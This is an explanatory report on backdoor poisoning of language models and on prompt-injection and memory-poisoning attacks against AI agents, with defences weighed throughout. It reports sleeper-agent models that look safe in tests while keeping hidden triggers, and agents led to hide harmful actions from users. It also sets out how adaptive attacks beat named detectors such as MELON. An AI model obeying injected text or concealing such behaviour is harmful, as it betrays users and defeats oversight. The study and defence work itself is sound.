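The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained the models to act as agents, using only clean data, through example answers, human preferences and practice on command-line tasks. They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would turn up in normal work on that company's computers.

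Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. After all the clean training, the results were:

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate on a single attempt would be lower, but a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

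The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. The figures above come from documents that state the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. When the documents were instead sample conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger, the largest model's success rate with file paths was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than it can correct a false belief. Ordinary prose is also harder for defenders to filter out.

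So a harmful backdoor can get from web text into a working agent, but the 250-document figure does not apply here. The 0.1% dose was 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents. To reach that dose through web comments, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated. When Hu and colleagues cut the dose to 2,500 documents, the rare-string attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. These short documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, close to the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. A similar amount of poisoned text produced a reliable backdoor for gibberish but a very weak one for a harmful command. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for the file-path trigger, which was far more effective at the full dose.

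It is also unclear how well poisoning works on models as large as the leading commercial ones. The attack by Hu and colleagues grew stronger with every increase in model size. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite when they used poisoned text to make models prefer one brand over another. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poison raised the preference by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning and by less than 3 afterwards, while smaller models kept more of the effect. One possible reason is that the brand preference had no trigger, so it could affect any answer and ordinary fine-tuning had more opportunity to change it. A rare trigger may never appear in clean data. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and both used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

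### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The safety training that developers already give models before release can fail to remove backdoors. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger was present, for example by writing insecure code, and then applied standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor.

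Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* persisted more in larger models and in those trained to reason privately before answering. Training on good examples worked best for removing the backdoors, especially in small models, which fits the team's own success in removing the German backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so their work did not show whether backdoors planted through poisoned web data would last as long. Hu and colleagues partly answered that question. Their file-path backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after training on example answers, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It barely worked before the training on example answers, because the model had not yet learned to act as an agent. A developer who tested only the newly pretrained model would probably have missed it.

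*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors whose triggers were unknown. The method disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. It worked in the models the researchers tested, but this does not guarantee that it will remove an unknown backdoor.

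Together, these results suggest that safety training removes a backdoor mainly when it happens to cover the hidden behaviour. Developers can make this more likely by training against the harms they fear most, but they cannot cover every possible trigger and response.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. It began in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to cover removal as well as detection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on the results.

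The programme focused on finished models because many organisations get a model from someone else and never see its training data. Research teams wrote detectors, and separate evaluation teams tested them on models the researchers could not access. The tests began with image classifiers and later included text models, game-playing agents and large language models. NIST also ran a public leaderboard and released datasets so that outsiders could take part.

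Two approaches to detection emerged. Weight analysis is fast and looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It worked best on small models when the detector had a set of known clean and poisoned models for comparison, but on large models the signal became too faint. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave, which takes much more computing power. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

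Some models had triggers that nobody had planted. For example, a classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a deliberate backdoor. If a detector flags such a model, the weakness is real but isn't evidence of sabotage.

Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and nobody found a way to remove a backdoor and be confident that no trace remained. Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They argue that traditional detection is infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. This seems right for a search through all possible triggers, but a scanner can avoid most of that search if it can get clues about the trigger from the model itself.

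### Scanners for language models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three such clues. When a trigger is present, the model attends to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes unusually predictable. Backdoored models also tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can repeat parts of them when prompted with the special markers that format conversations. A fragment of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not need to find the exact phrase.

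The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs the model's files, but no further training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) poisoned with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that produce varied insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

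False alarms matter because backdoored models are probably rare. Suppose a website offers 100,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. A scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would find about 9 of the 10, but it would also flag about 1,000 clean models that someone would have to investigate. Some scanners raise false alarms far more often. The one in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified all three backdoored models in its first test but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious.

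Microsoft's clues may also be weaker for other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered the backdoor. This tested the assumption that models leak their triggers, but did not run Microsoft's complete scanner. A topic or tone can be expressed in many ways, so there may be no single phrase for the model to memorise.

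The evidence on inexact triggers is mixed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports Microsoft's finding, reporting that words other than the planted trigger also set off several backdoors. However, Souly and colleagues found that their German backdoor seldom responded to similar-looking triggers, and that further training on clean data made it more exact. Microsoft planted its test backdoors in existing models, but poisoning early in training could produce a more precise trigger, which would be harder to find.

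*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes another scanner, which ranks every token in the vocabulary using only a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Both models in the test had only about 360 million parameters, so the result does not contradict TrojAI's finding that weight analysis gets worse as models grow. Khilar also trained eight models to evade the scanner. The trigger was still clear in some part of each model's weights, but it no longer came first in the scanner's overall ranking.

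Defenders with access to a model's internal activity can also monitor it as the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers called linear probes could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance, even when their training examples did not include the trigger. The paper also warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

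All these methods need access to the model's weights or internal activity. The company in the mail example rents its model, so the developer or host would have to do the scanning. The company does control what the assistant is allowed to do, and Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to place a defence there. Whatever the trigger was, their agent had to issue a command to do any harm, and software outside the model can block that command or ask a person to approve it.

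## Experiments with hidden instructions in what AI agents read

If an agent reads messages from strangers, an attacker without access to its training can still try to control it by writing instructions into a message. This is called indirect prompt injection. Researchers can test it more easily than a backdoor because they only have to insert text and watch what the agent does. In their experiments, the attacks succeed anywhere from almost never to almost always, and much of the difference comes from how hard the simulated attacker tried.

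### How a benchmark tests an agent

Greshake and colleagues (2023) attacked real applications by planting text in material that the applications read. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit Greshake's team, along with Perez and Ribeiro (2022), with distinguishing this indirect injection from direct injection, in which the user types the malicious instruction.

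Such demonstrations could not show which models or defences were better, so researchers built benchmarks. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes several of them. InjecAgent covers harmful actions and the theft of private data, AgentDojo puts agents through realistic tasks that involve untrusted tool data, and WASP tests agents that browse the web. AgentDojo has become the most popular. For the mail assistant, a case built in the same way could look like this:

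1. The user task is an ordinary request, such as summarising the week's messages about a project.
2. The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as getting a certain file sent to an outside address.
3. The benchmark inserts the attack text where an outsider could put it, such as in the body of one message.
4. The agent works in a simulated office until it stops calling tools.
5. One program checks whether the agent completed the user task, and another checks whether the file went to the outside address.

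*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures for such tests. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the injection task. The other two are the shares of user tasks that the agent completes with and without an attack. These two matter because an agent that refused to read any mail would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless.

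Early benchmarks used a small, fixed set of attack texts. Developers could tune a defence to stop those texts, but a real attacker would then rewrite them.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to how the particular defence reacts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. Ten of the defences dealt mainly with prompt injection, and the other two dealt with jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

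For most of the injection defences, the researchers ran an automated search on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 tries per case. A language model wrote new attack texts, the search program tried them on the defended agent, and a second model scored each text from 1 to 10 on how close it came to working. The program kept a varied set of the best texts and gave them back to the first model to improve.

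Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting sets trusted text apart with special markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded between 0% and 28% of the time against these defences, depending on the model. The adaptive attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models. On the fourth, GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

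The results for two of the models, including several detectors, were:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
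| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A company that tested any of these products on that model with the fixed attack would therefore have measured perfect protection, whether or not the product worked.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger might lack. For example, the search program used against the detectors had access to their confidence scores after each try. But anyone can download some of these detectors and practise on them in private.

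Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest for human attackers with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search program attempted, at least one human succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, so part of the humans' advantage came from having many people try.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was smaller in tests by He and colleagues. They used six adaptive methods against seven defences and an undefended model with 4 billion parameters. The average of the highest success rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Even this smaller gap may overstate the effect of adapting, because they ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable and the fixed attacks on 420 cases.

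### A public contest with hidden effects

An injection is most useful to an attacker when the agent's answer still looks normal, because a victim who notices an attack can limit the damage. Dziemian and colleagues tested such injections in a three-week public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from AI companies and the UK and US governments' AI institutes.

Each scenario began partway through an agent's work. In one, a user had asked an assistant to check for urgent messages. The attacker controlled the text of a marketing email and had to use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had performed the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer hid it.

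The contest drew 464 participants, who made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. Every model failed at least some of the time. Success rates per attempt included:

- 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro
- 4.8% for Kimi K2
- 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5
- 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5
- 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5

These figures count only the attacks that met all of a scenario's conditions, so they understate how often the models performed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed it in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions on its final answer in about half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 performed it in at most 3% of attempts and met the conditions on its final answer in about a quarter of those cases.

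More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test but very different attack success rates. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than general ability. The low attack success rates for all three Claude models fit that explanation.

They also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44–81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus. One family of nearly identical texts, which presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Defenders can block that wording once they know it, but its success across so many scenarios and models suggests that the models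 share a weakness.

The participants could see the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Someone attacking a real company would usually have to guess both, so the success rates are probably higher than a similar attacker would achieve in practice. But the contest gave attackers only one message per attempt, so they could not build up an attack over several exchanges. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off. In the replay test, Kimi K2 failed 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

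### What a small success rate means over many tries

A success rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5%, this gives 4.9% after 10 tries, 39% after 100 and 92% after 500.

The contest shows that the independence assumption can be far from true. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 of the scenarios (80%), but they broke 13.

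The formula overestimates in this case because some scenarios were much harder than others. If a tenth of a model's tasks have a 5% chance of failure per try and the rest have none, the average is still 0.5%, but even thousands of tries would break only a tenth of the tasks. Participants also spread their attempts unevenly, which has a similar effect. However, the formula can underestimate if attackers learn from their failures, because their tries improve.

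An attacker who does not care which victim is compromised can avoid this problem. If the average success rate is 0.5%, sending one message to each of 1,000 companies would compromise five of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But the attacker risks exposure with every failed message, and a single report could lead the model's developer to block the text for everyone.

### Sixteen cooperating attackers

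By autumn 2026, the contest's attacks had largely stopped working on newer models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on less than 1% of replayed attacks. They wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved.

The experiment used 100 scenarios and 249 simulated tools from 53 areas, such as banking, travel and home appliances. In each scenario, the user's request needs tools from one area, and the attacker tries to trigger a single call to a tool from an unrelated area. For example, a student books a chemistry lesson, and the attacker tries to make the model record a blood pressure reading. The attack text goes into the result of the last tool call. An attack succeeds only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the values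 the attacker wanted.

The attacker was a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. Each team started with a different strategy, taken from a collection the researchers had built by attacking an older Gemini model. Each agent could test up to 20 texts, for a maximum of 320 tries per scenario. After each try, the agent saw the score and the target's visible behaviour. The agents could look up the best texts found so far and leave notes for each other. The search stopped as soon as one agent succeeded.

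With Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested, running all 16 agents, the target models resisted in the following shares of scenarios:

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 tries | Resisted 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

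So even the best model failed in a third of the scenarios, and four of the seven failed in almost all of them.

These figures may underestimate what the swarm could do, because the researchers kept the collection of strategies fixed during the tests. In a separate test against Gemini 3.8 Flash, they started with an empty collection and added a strategy after successful attacks. The model resisted all 150 tries in 5% of scenarios, compared with 34% when the collection was fixed. A real attacker could learn from one victim to the next in the same way.

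### Why the contest and the swarm give such different results

The two scores differ partly because the contest score is the share of single attacks that succeed, while the swarm score counts a scenario as lost if any of 320 tries succeeds. By the formula above, a success rate of 0.13% per try would break 34% of scenarios, the share that Gemini 4 Argon lost. A model could therefore fail on less than 1% of replayed attacks and still do badly against a persistent attacker. The swarm's tries weren't really independent, though. The swarm broke 13 of the 100 scenarios in the first 150 tries and 21 more in the remaining 170, whereas a constant rate would have given about 18 and 16, which suggests that the agents improved as they went.

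The attacker's strength also made a large difference. The contest's attacks had been written against older models, but the swarm wrote new ones for each target. When Kurakin and colleagues used any of three weaker Gemini models as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 tries in every scenario. When the attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon, the target resisted in 87% of scenarios. The stronger attacker's agents settled on promising texts faster and were better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task.

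The swarm's goals were also harmless, such as recording a blood pressure reading. A model may refuse to send a password to a stranger because it recognises theft, even if it has mistaken the stranger's text for an order. Kurakin and colleagues chose goals that would not prompt such a refusal, to measure whether models can tell whose instructions to follow, separately from what they know about security. They argue that harmless steps can add up to an attack, as when someone lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals. This is a reasonable concern, but their test required only one step, so it does not show how often an attacker could get the same model to carry out a whole harmful sequence.

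Finally, the researchers switched off the defences outside the Gemini models. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes such defences, which include safeguards in the surrounding system and separate models that detect malicious instructions. Without them, the swarm results probably exaggerate the risk to Google's finished products. Their absence may explain less of the contrast with the contest, which also tested models rather than complete products.

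In a smaller experiment in the same study, Kurakin and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash, with its outside defences on, in 80 AgentDojo cases. The attacks succeeded in 6 cases (7.5%) within 25 tries. In the main experiment, GLM-5.3 had beaten the same model in about 89% of scenarios within 150 tries. The gap suggests the combined effect of changing the goals, the defences and the number of tries, but because all three changed at once, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

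### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model to separate instructions from data. StruQ, for example, uses reserved markers to separate the two and trains the model to ignore any instructions in the data. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that ignores the injected instruction. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, SecAlign's successor.

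Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against StruQ in every case tested and against Meta-SecAlign in 96% of cases. Most of the successful texts imitated messages from the system itself. Both defences had trained models to recognise certain kinds of injection, but the attacker found other kinds that worked.

A broader approach is adversarial training against injections, which requires varied attacks. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the added training attacks clustered around two templates. After this training, an unfamiliar family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. The paper also reports that when Anthropic trained a model to spot injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to obey instructions in text that users pasted in.

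OpenAI has described the largest known effort of this kind. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. One round of training works like this:

1. The program takes an ordinary agent task, such as searching the web or fixing code, and picks a place where an outsider could insert text.
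2. The attacker receives a goal, such as stealing a password file, and tries out texts on the defender.
3. The attacker submits its best text, and the program rejects it if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the text in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
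6. Training adjusts both models to earn more.

In early trials with only one defender, the attacker tended to reuse a narrow set of tricks. Training it against several defenders with different weaknesses made it more inventive. The final version, GPT-Red, started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its commercial models. In scenarios from Gray Swan's contest, it found more successful attacks than the human participants had. After practising in a simulation, it also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

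OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. Replays of the human contestants' attacks all failed. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of direct injections of a type that imitates the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had no training against GPT-Red or its predecessors.

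GPT-5.6 did worse on types of task and attack that the researchers had kept out of its training. It resisted from just over 50% to 89% of those attacks, depending on the test set. The tests were hard because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked on other models, and scoring errors sometimes made a perfect result impossible. Still, the results suggest that the protection weakens as attacks become less familiar. The tests left out the protective layers around the model, so the finished product may be safer.

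Most of these tests used the same attacker that helped train the model, which is another reason for caution. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that humans may find types of attack that GPT-Red missed. The choice of attacker can also bias comparisons between companies. Gray Swan sells tests with its own trained attacker, Shade. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against using its Shade results to compare models because Shade trained against Claude models.

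A high success rate is also a poor measure of how many different weaknesses an attacker has found. Damianakis and Psounis therefore measured coverage, the share of known injection techniques that work at least once against a model. Their program tries each of 132 ways of phrasing an injection and then improves the ones that fail. More than 90% of the main techniques worked at least once against Qwen3.6-35B. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the most resistant model they tested. Their program still succeeded against it 20–50% more often than other recent attack programs did, so a developer who had used only those programs would have overestimated the model's safety.

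He and colleagues instead trained models to check before each action whether it follows from the user's request, which stays the same however many times an attacker rewords an injection. The researchers also rewarded their simulated attacker for trying new methods. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against one trained model and 3.75% against another. These results look promising, but the defence's designers ran the tests, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked just as good in their designers' tests.

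### How detectors work

A company can put a detector in front of the model instead of changing it. Ball and colleagues proved that no such filter can be perfect for every model, but their proof does not establish how well real filters work. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are all small language models trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. They score each new text, and the software blocks any text that scores above a threshold.

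The detectors in the table above stopped some attacks, and PIGuard did best, but the adaptive attacker beat each of them in about half the cases or more. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes. One claimed that company policy required deleting a temporary file after every calendar change. A detector that blocked notes like that would also have to block many genuine ones.

Some detectors interfered with normal work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence, but only 39% with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard. PromptGuard hardly affected the model's usefulness but gave little protection against the adaptive attack.

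*INFUSE* (2026), which ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models, found that filters designed to catch harmful chat messages were poor at spotting injections in an agent's surroundings. Strengthening the instructions given to the model was the best single defence in its tests. Given what happened to Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, this defence may lose its advantage against attackers who adapt to it.

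Two other detectors look for the effect of an injection. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and raises an alarm if the word is missing from the reply. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the outside text probably caused them.

Nasr and colleagues bypassed both Data Sentinel and MELON. Against Data Sentinel, they used texts that let the model repeat the word it checks for and then redefined the model's task. On one model, 76% of attacks succeeded against MELON even when the attacker knew nothing about the defense. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, it wrote instructions that took effect only in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

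### Why most alarms can be false

As with scanners for backdoors, even a detector that catches most attacks can be hard to use if attacks are rare. Suppose the company with the mail assistant receives 50,000 messages a day and five of them contain an injection. Suppose also that its detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages. These rates are assumptions, chosen to be fairly generous to the detector. On an average day:

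- true alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- false alarms: 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500

About 99% of the alarms are therefore false. If the software blocks every flagged message, the company loses 500 legitimate messages a day. If a person checks them instead, they will see more than a hundred harmless messages for every real attack and may well stop looking carefully.

In general, if a fraction r of messages are attacks, the detector catches a fraction d of them and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the share of alarms that are false is:

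f(1 − r) ÷ [f(1 − r) + dr]

For at least half of the alarms in this example to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.009% of ordinary messages, or roughly one in 11,000. The company could raise the threshold to approach that rate, but the detector would then miss more attacks. If an attacker adapted so that the detector caught only 10% of injections, it would find one every two days and still raise 500 false alarms a day.

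The company would do better to raise an alarm only when the detector flags a message and the assistant attempts a sensitive action, such as sending a file outside the company. If 1% of ordinary messages lead to such an action, and the detector is equally likely to flag those messages and others, false alarms fall from 500 a day to about five. True alarms stay at 4.5 a day if every injection makes the assistant attempt a sensitive action.

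## Experiments with poisoned memory, tools and messages between agents

An injection normally stops working when the conversation ends, because the software clears the model's input. To last longer, the attacker's text must be stored where the software will load it again, such as a searchable folder, the agent's memory, a tool description or a message that another agent passes on.

### Planted documents

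Retrieval software usually converts the question and every stored text into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are close together for texts with similar meanings. It then gives the model the few texts closest to the question. A planted document therefore has to resemble the question closely enough for the software to pick it, and then lead the model to give the attacker's answer instead of the one in the genuine documents.

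*PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack that met both conditions 90% of the time, using five planted texts per target question in a database of millions. The size of the database gave little protection because the model sees only the texts that the software retrieves. But *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that this attack works only if the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. If the mail assistant retrieved four genuine invoices from a supplier and one planted document with false bank details, the attack would probably fail. It is much more likely to succeed when only one genuine document answers the question.

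One remedy is to keep critical information in a separate index that accepts only checked documents, and to search it alongside the general one. The company could store suppliers' bank details there. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) rates this as easy to maintain but costly to build, and notes that poisoned text can still enter through the general index.

A newer test, *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), measured the two conditions separately on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The researchers gave an agent 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and chat tasks. They added the attacker's text only once per sequence, to a tool result during the first task. Each later task started with a cleared input, so the text could have an effect only if the agent's memory software had stored and then retrieved it.

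In a comparison of five open-source memory systems, the software retrieved the attacker's text in 33% to 90% of later tasks, depending on the system. When it did, the agent carried out the attacker's goal only 14% to 24% of the time. Graphiti had the lowest retrieval rate, although it stored the text in almost every run. Its search returns short facts about how things are related instead of whole records, and these often left out the attacker's instruction.

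Yang and colleagues then had another model improve the text through practice runs. Retrieval changed little in most systems, but the agent now obeyed the retrieved text 29% to 64% of the time. With Graphiti, the improved text achieved the attacker's goal during the first task in 4% of runs and during at least one later task in 30%, so a test that ended after the first task would have missed most of these attacks.

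### How a false memory gets stored

Some assistants save a memory by calling a tool during the conversation. In others, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and decides what to keep. Either way, a model has to judge whether a statement about the user came from the user or from a document the user asked about. An attacker exploits this by writing a document that presents a false preference as worth remembering, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain service. If the model saves this preference, the software retrieves it as the user's when the user later asks for an export.

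*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models with 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. The attackers had no access to the memory store and used a single reusable template refined by an automated search. In 200 of the pairs, the false memory was meant to change what an agent did, and in the rest, the assistant's opinions or manner.

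To measure the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues put false memories among genuine ones and started new conversations. When the new request was related to the false memory, a separate model that selected relevant memories picked it 94% to 98% of the time in the agent tests. The other two stages varied more:

| Model | Stored the false memory | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% |
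| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% |

Across all stages combined, the agent attacks succeeded 3% to 66% of the time for related requests and at most 5% for unrelated ones. An attacker therefore needs some idea of what the user will ask later, though requests such as exporting a file or paying an invoice are not hard to guess.

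Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the hardest model to plant a false memory in, but it still acted on most of the false memories it retrieved. The best time to defend against the attack is therefore when a memory is being written. The surrounding software also affects whether a model stores false memories. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer when Pulipaka and colleagues presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude's or Gemini's software.

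Another defence was to instruct the models not to form memories from outside text. On Kimi K2.6, an optimised version of this instruction cut storage of false opinions and preferences from 95% to 6%, but an adaptive attack raised it to 65%. A simpler instruction combined with markers around outside text did better, limiting storage under the adaptive attack to 3% or less on four of the six models. DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored 56% of the false memories, and GPT-5.4 stored 26%.

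*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents that readily save and retrieve memories are better at long tasks but easier to poison. A company could reduce the risk by having its assistant remember less, though the assistant would likely do worse at long tasks. Asking the user to approve each new memory is a compromise, provided the user can see where the memory came from and reads it before approving.

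### Ageing, copying and clean-up

Most tests start with an empty or nearly empty memory, which favours the attacker. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack, and the poisoned text then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. It affected none with the memory system Letta, although Letta had been among the most vulnerable systems when its memory was empty. But a low rate per task can add up, and with another system, Memora, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

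Some published memory attacks are impractical. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which software that removes duplicates would prevent. Yang and colleagues needed to insert their text only once.

Poisoned memories can also multiply without the attacker's help. When an agent carries out a planted instruction, the memory software records what it did, and the agent can later follow that record as a precedent. With the A-MEM system and the improved text, such copies were involved in 63% of the tasks in which poison resurfaced, often alongside the original. Deleting the original false entry would leave the copies in place. To remove them all, the company would need to know which entries came from which, and few records of an agent's work are designed to show this.

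### Tool descriptions that mislead or change

Agent software usually loads the descriptions of all connected tools at the start of each session. A false description can therefore affect the agent in every session, even if the agent never calls that tool.

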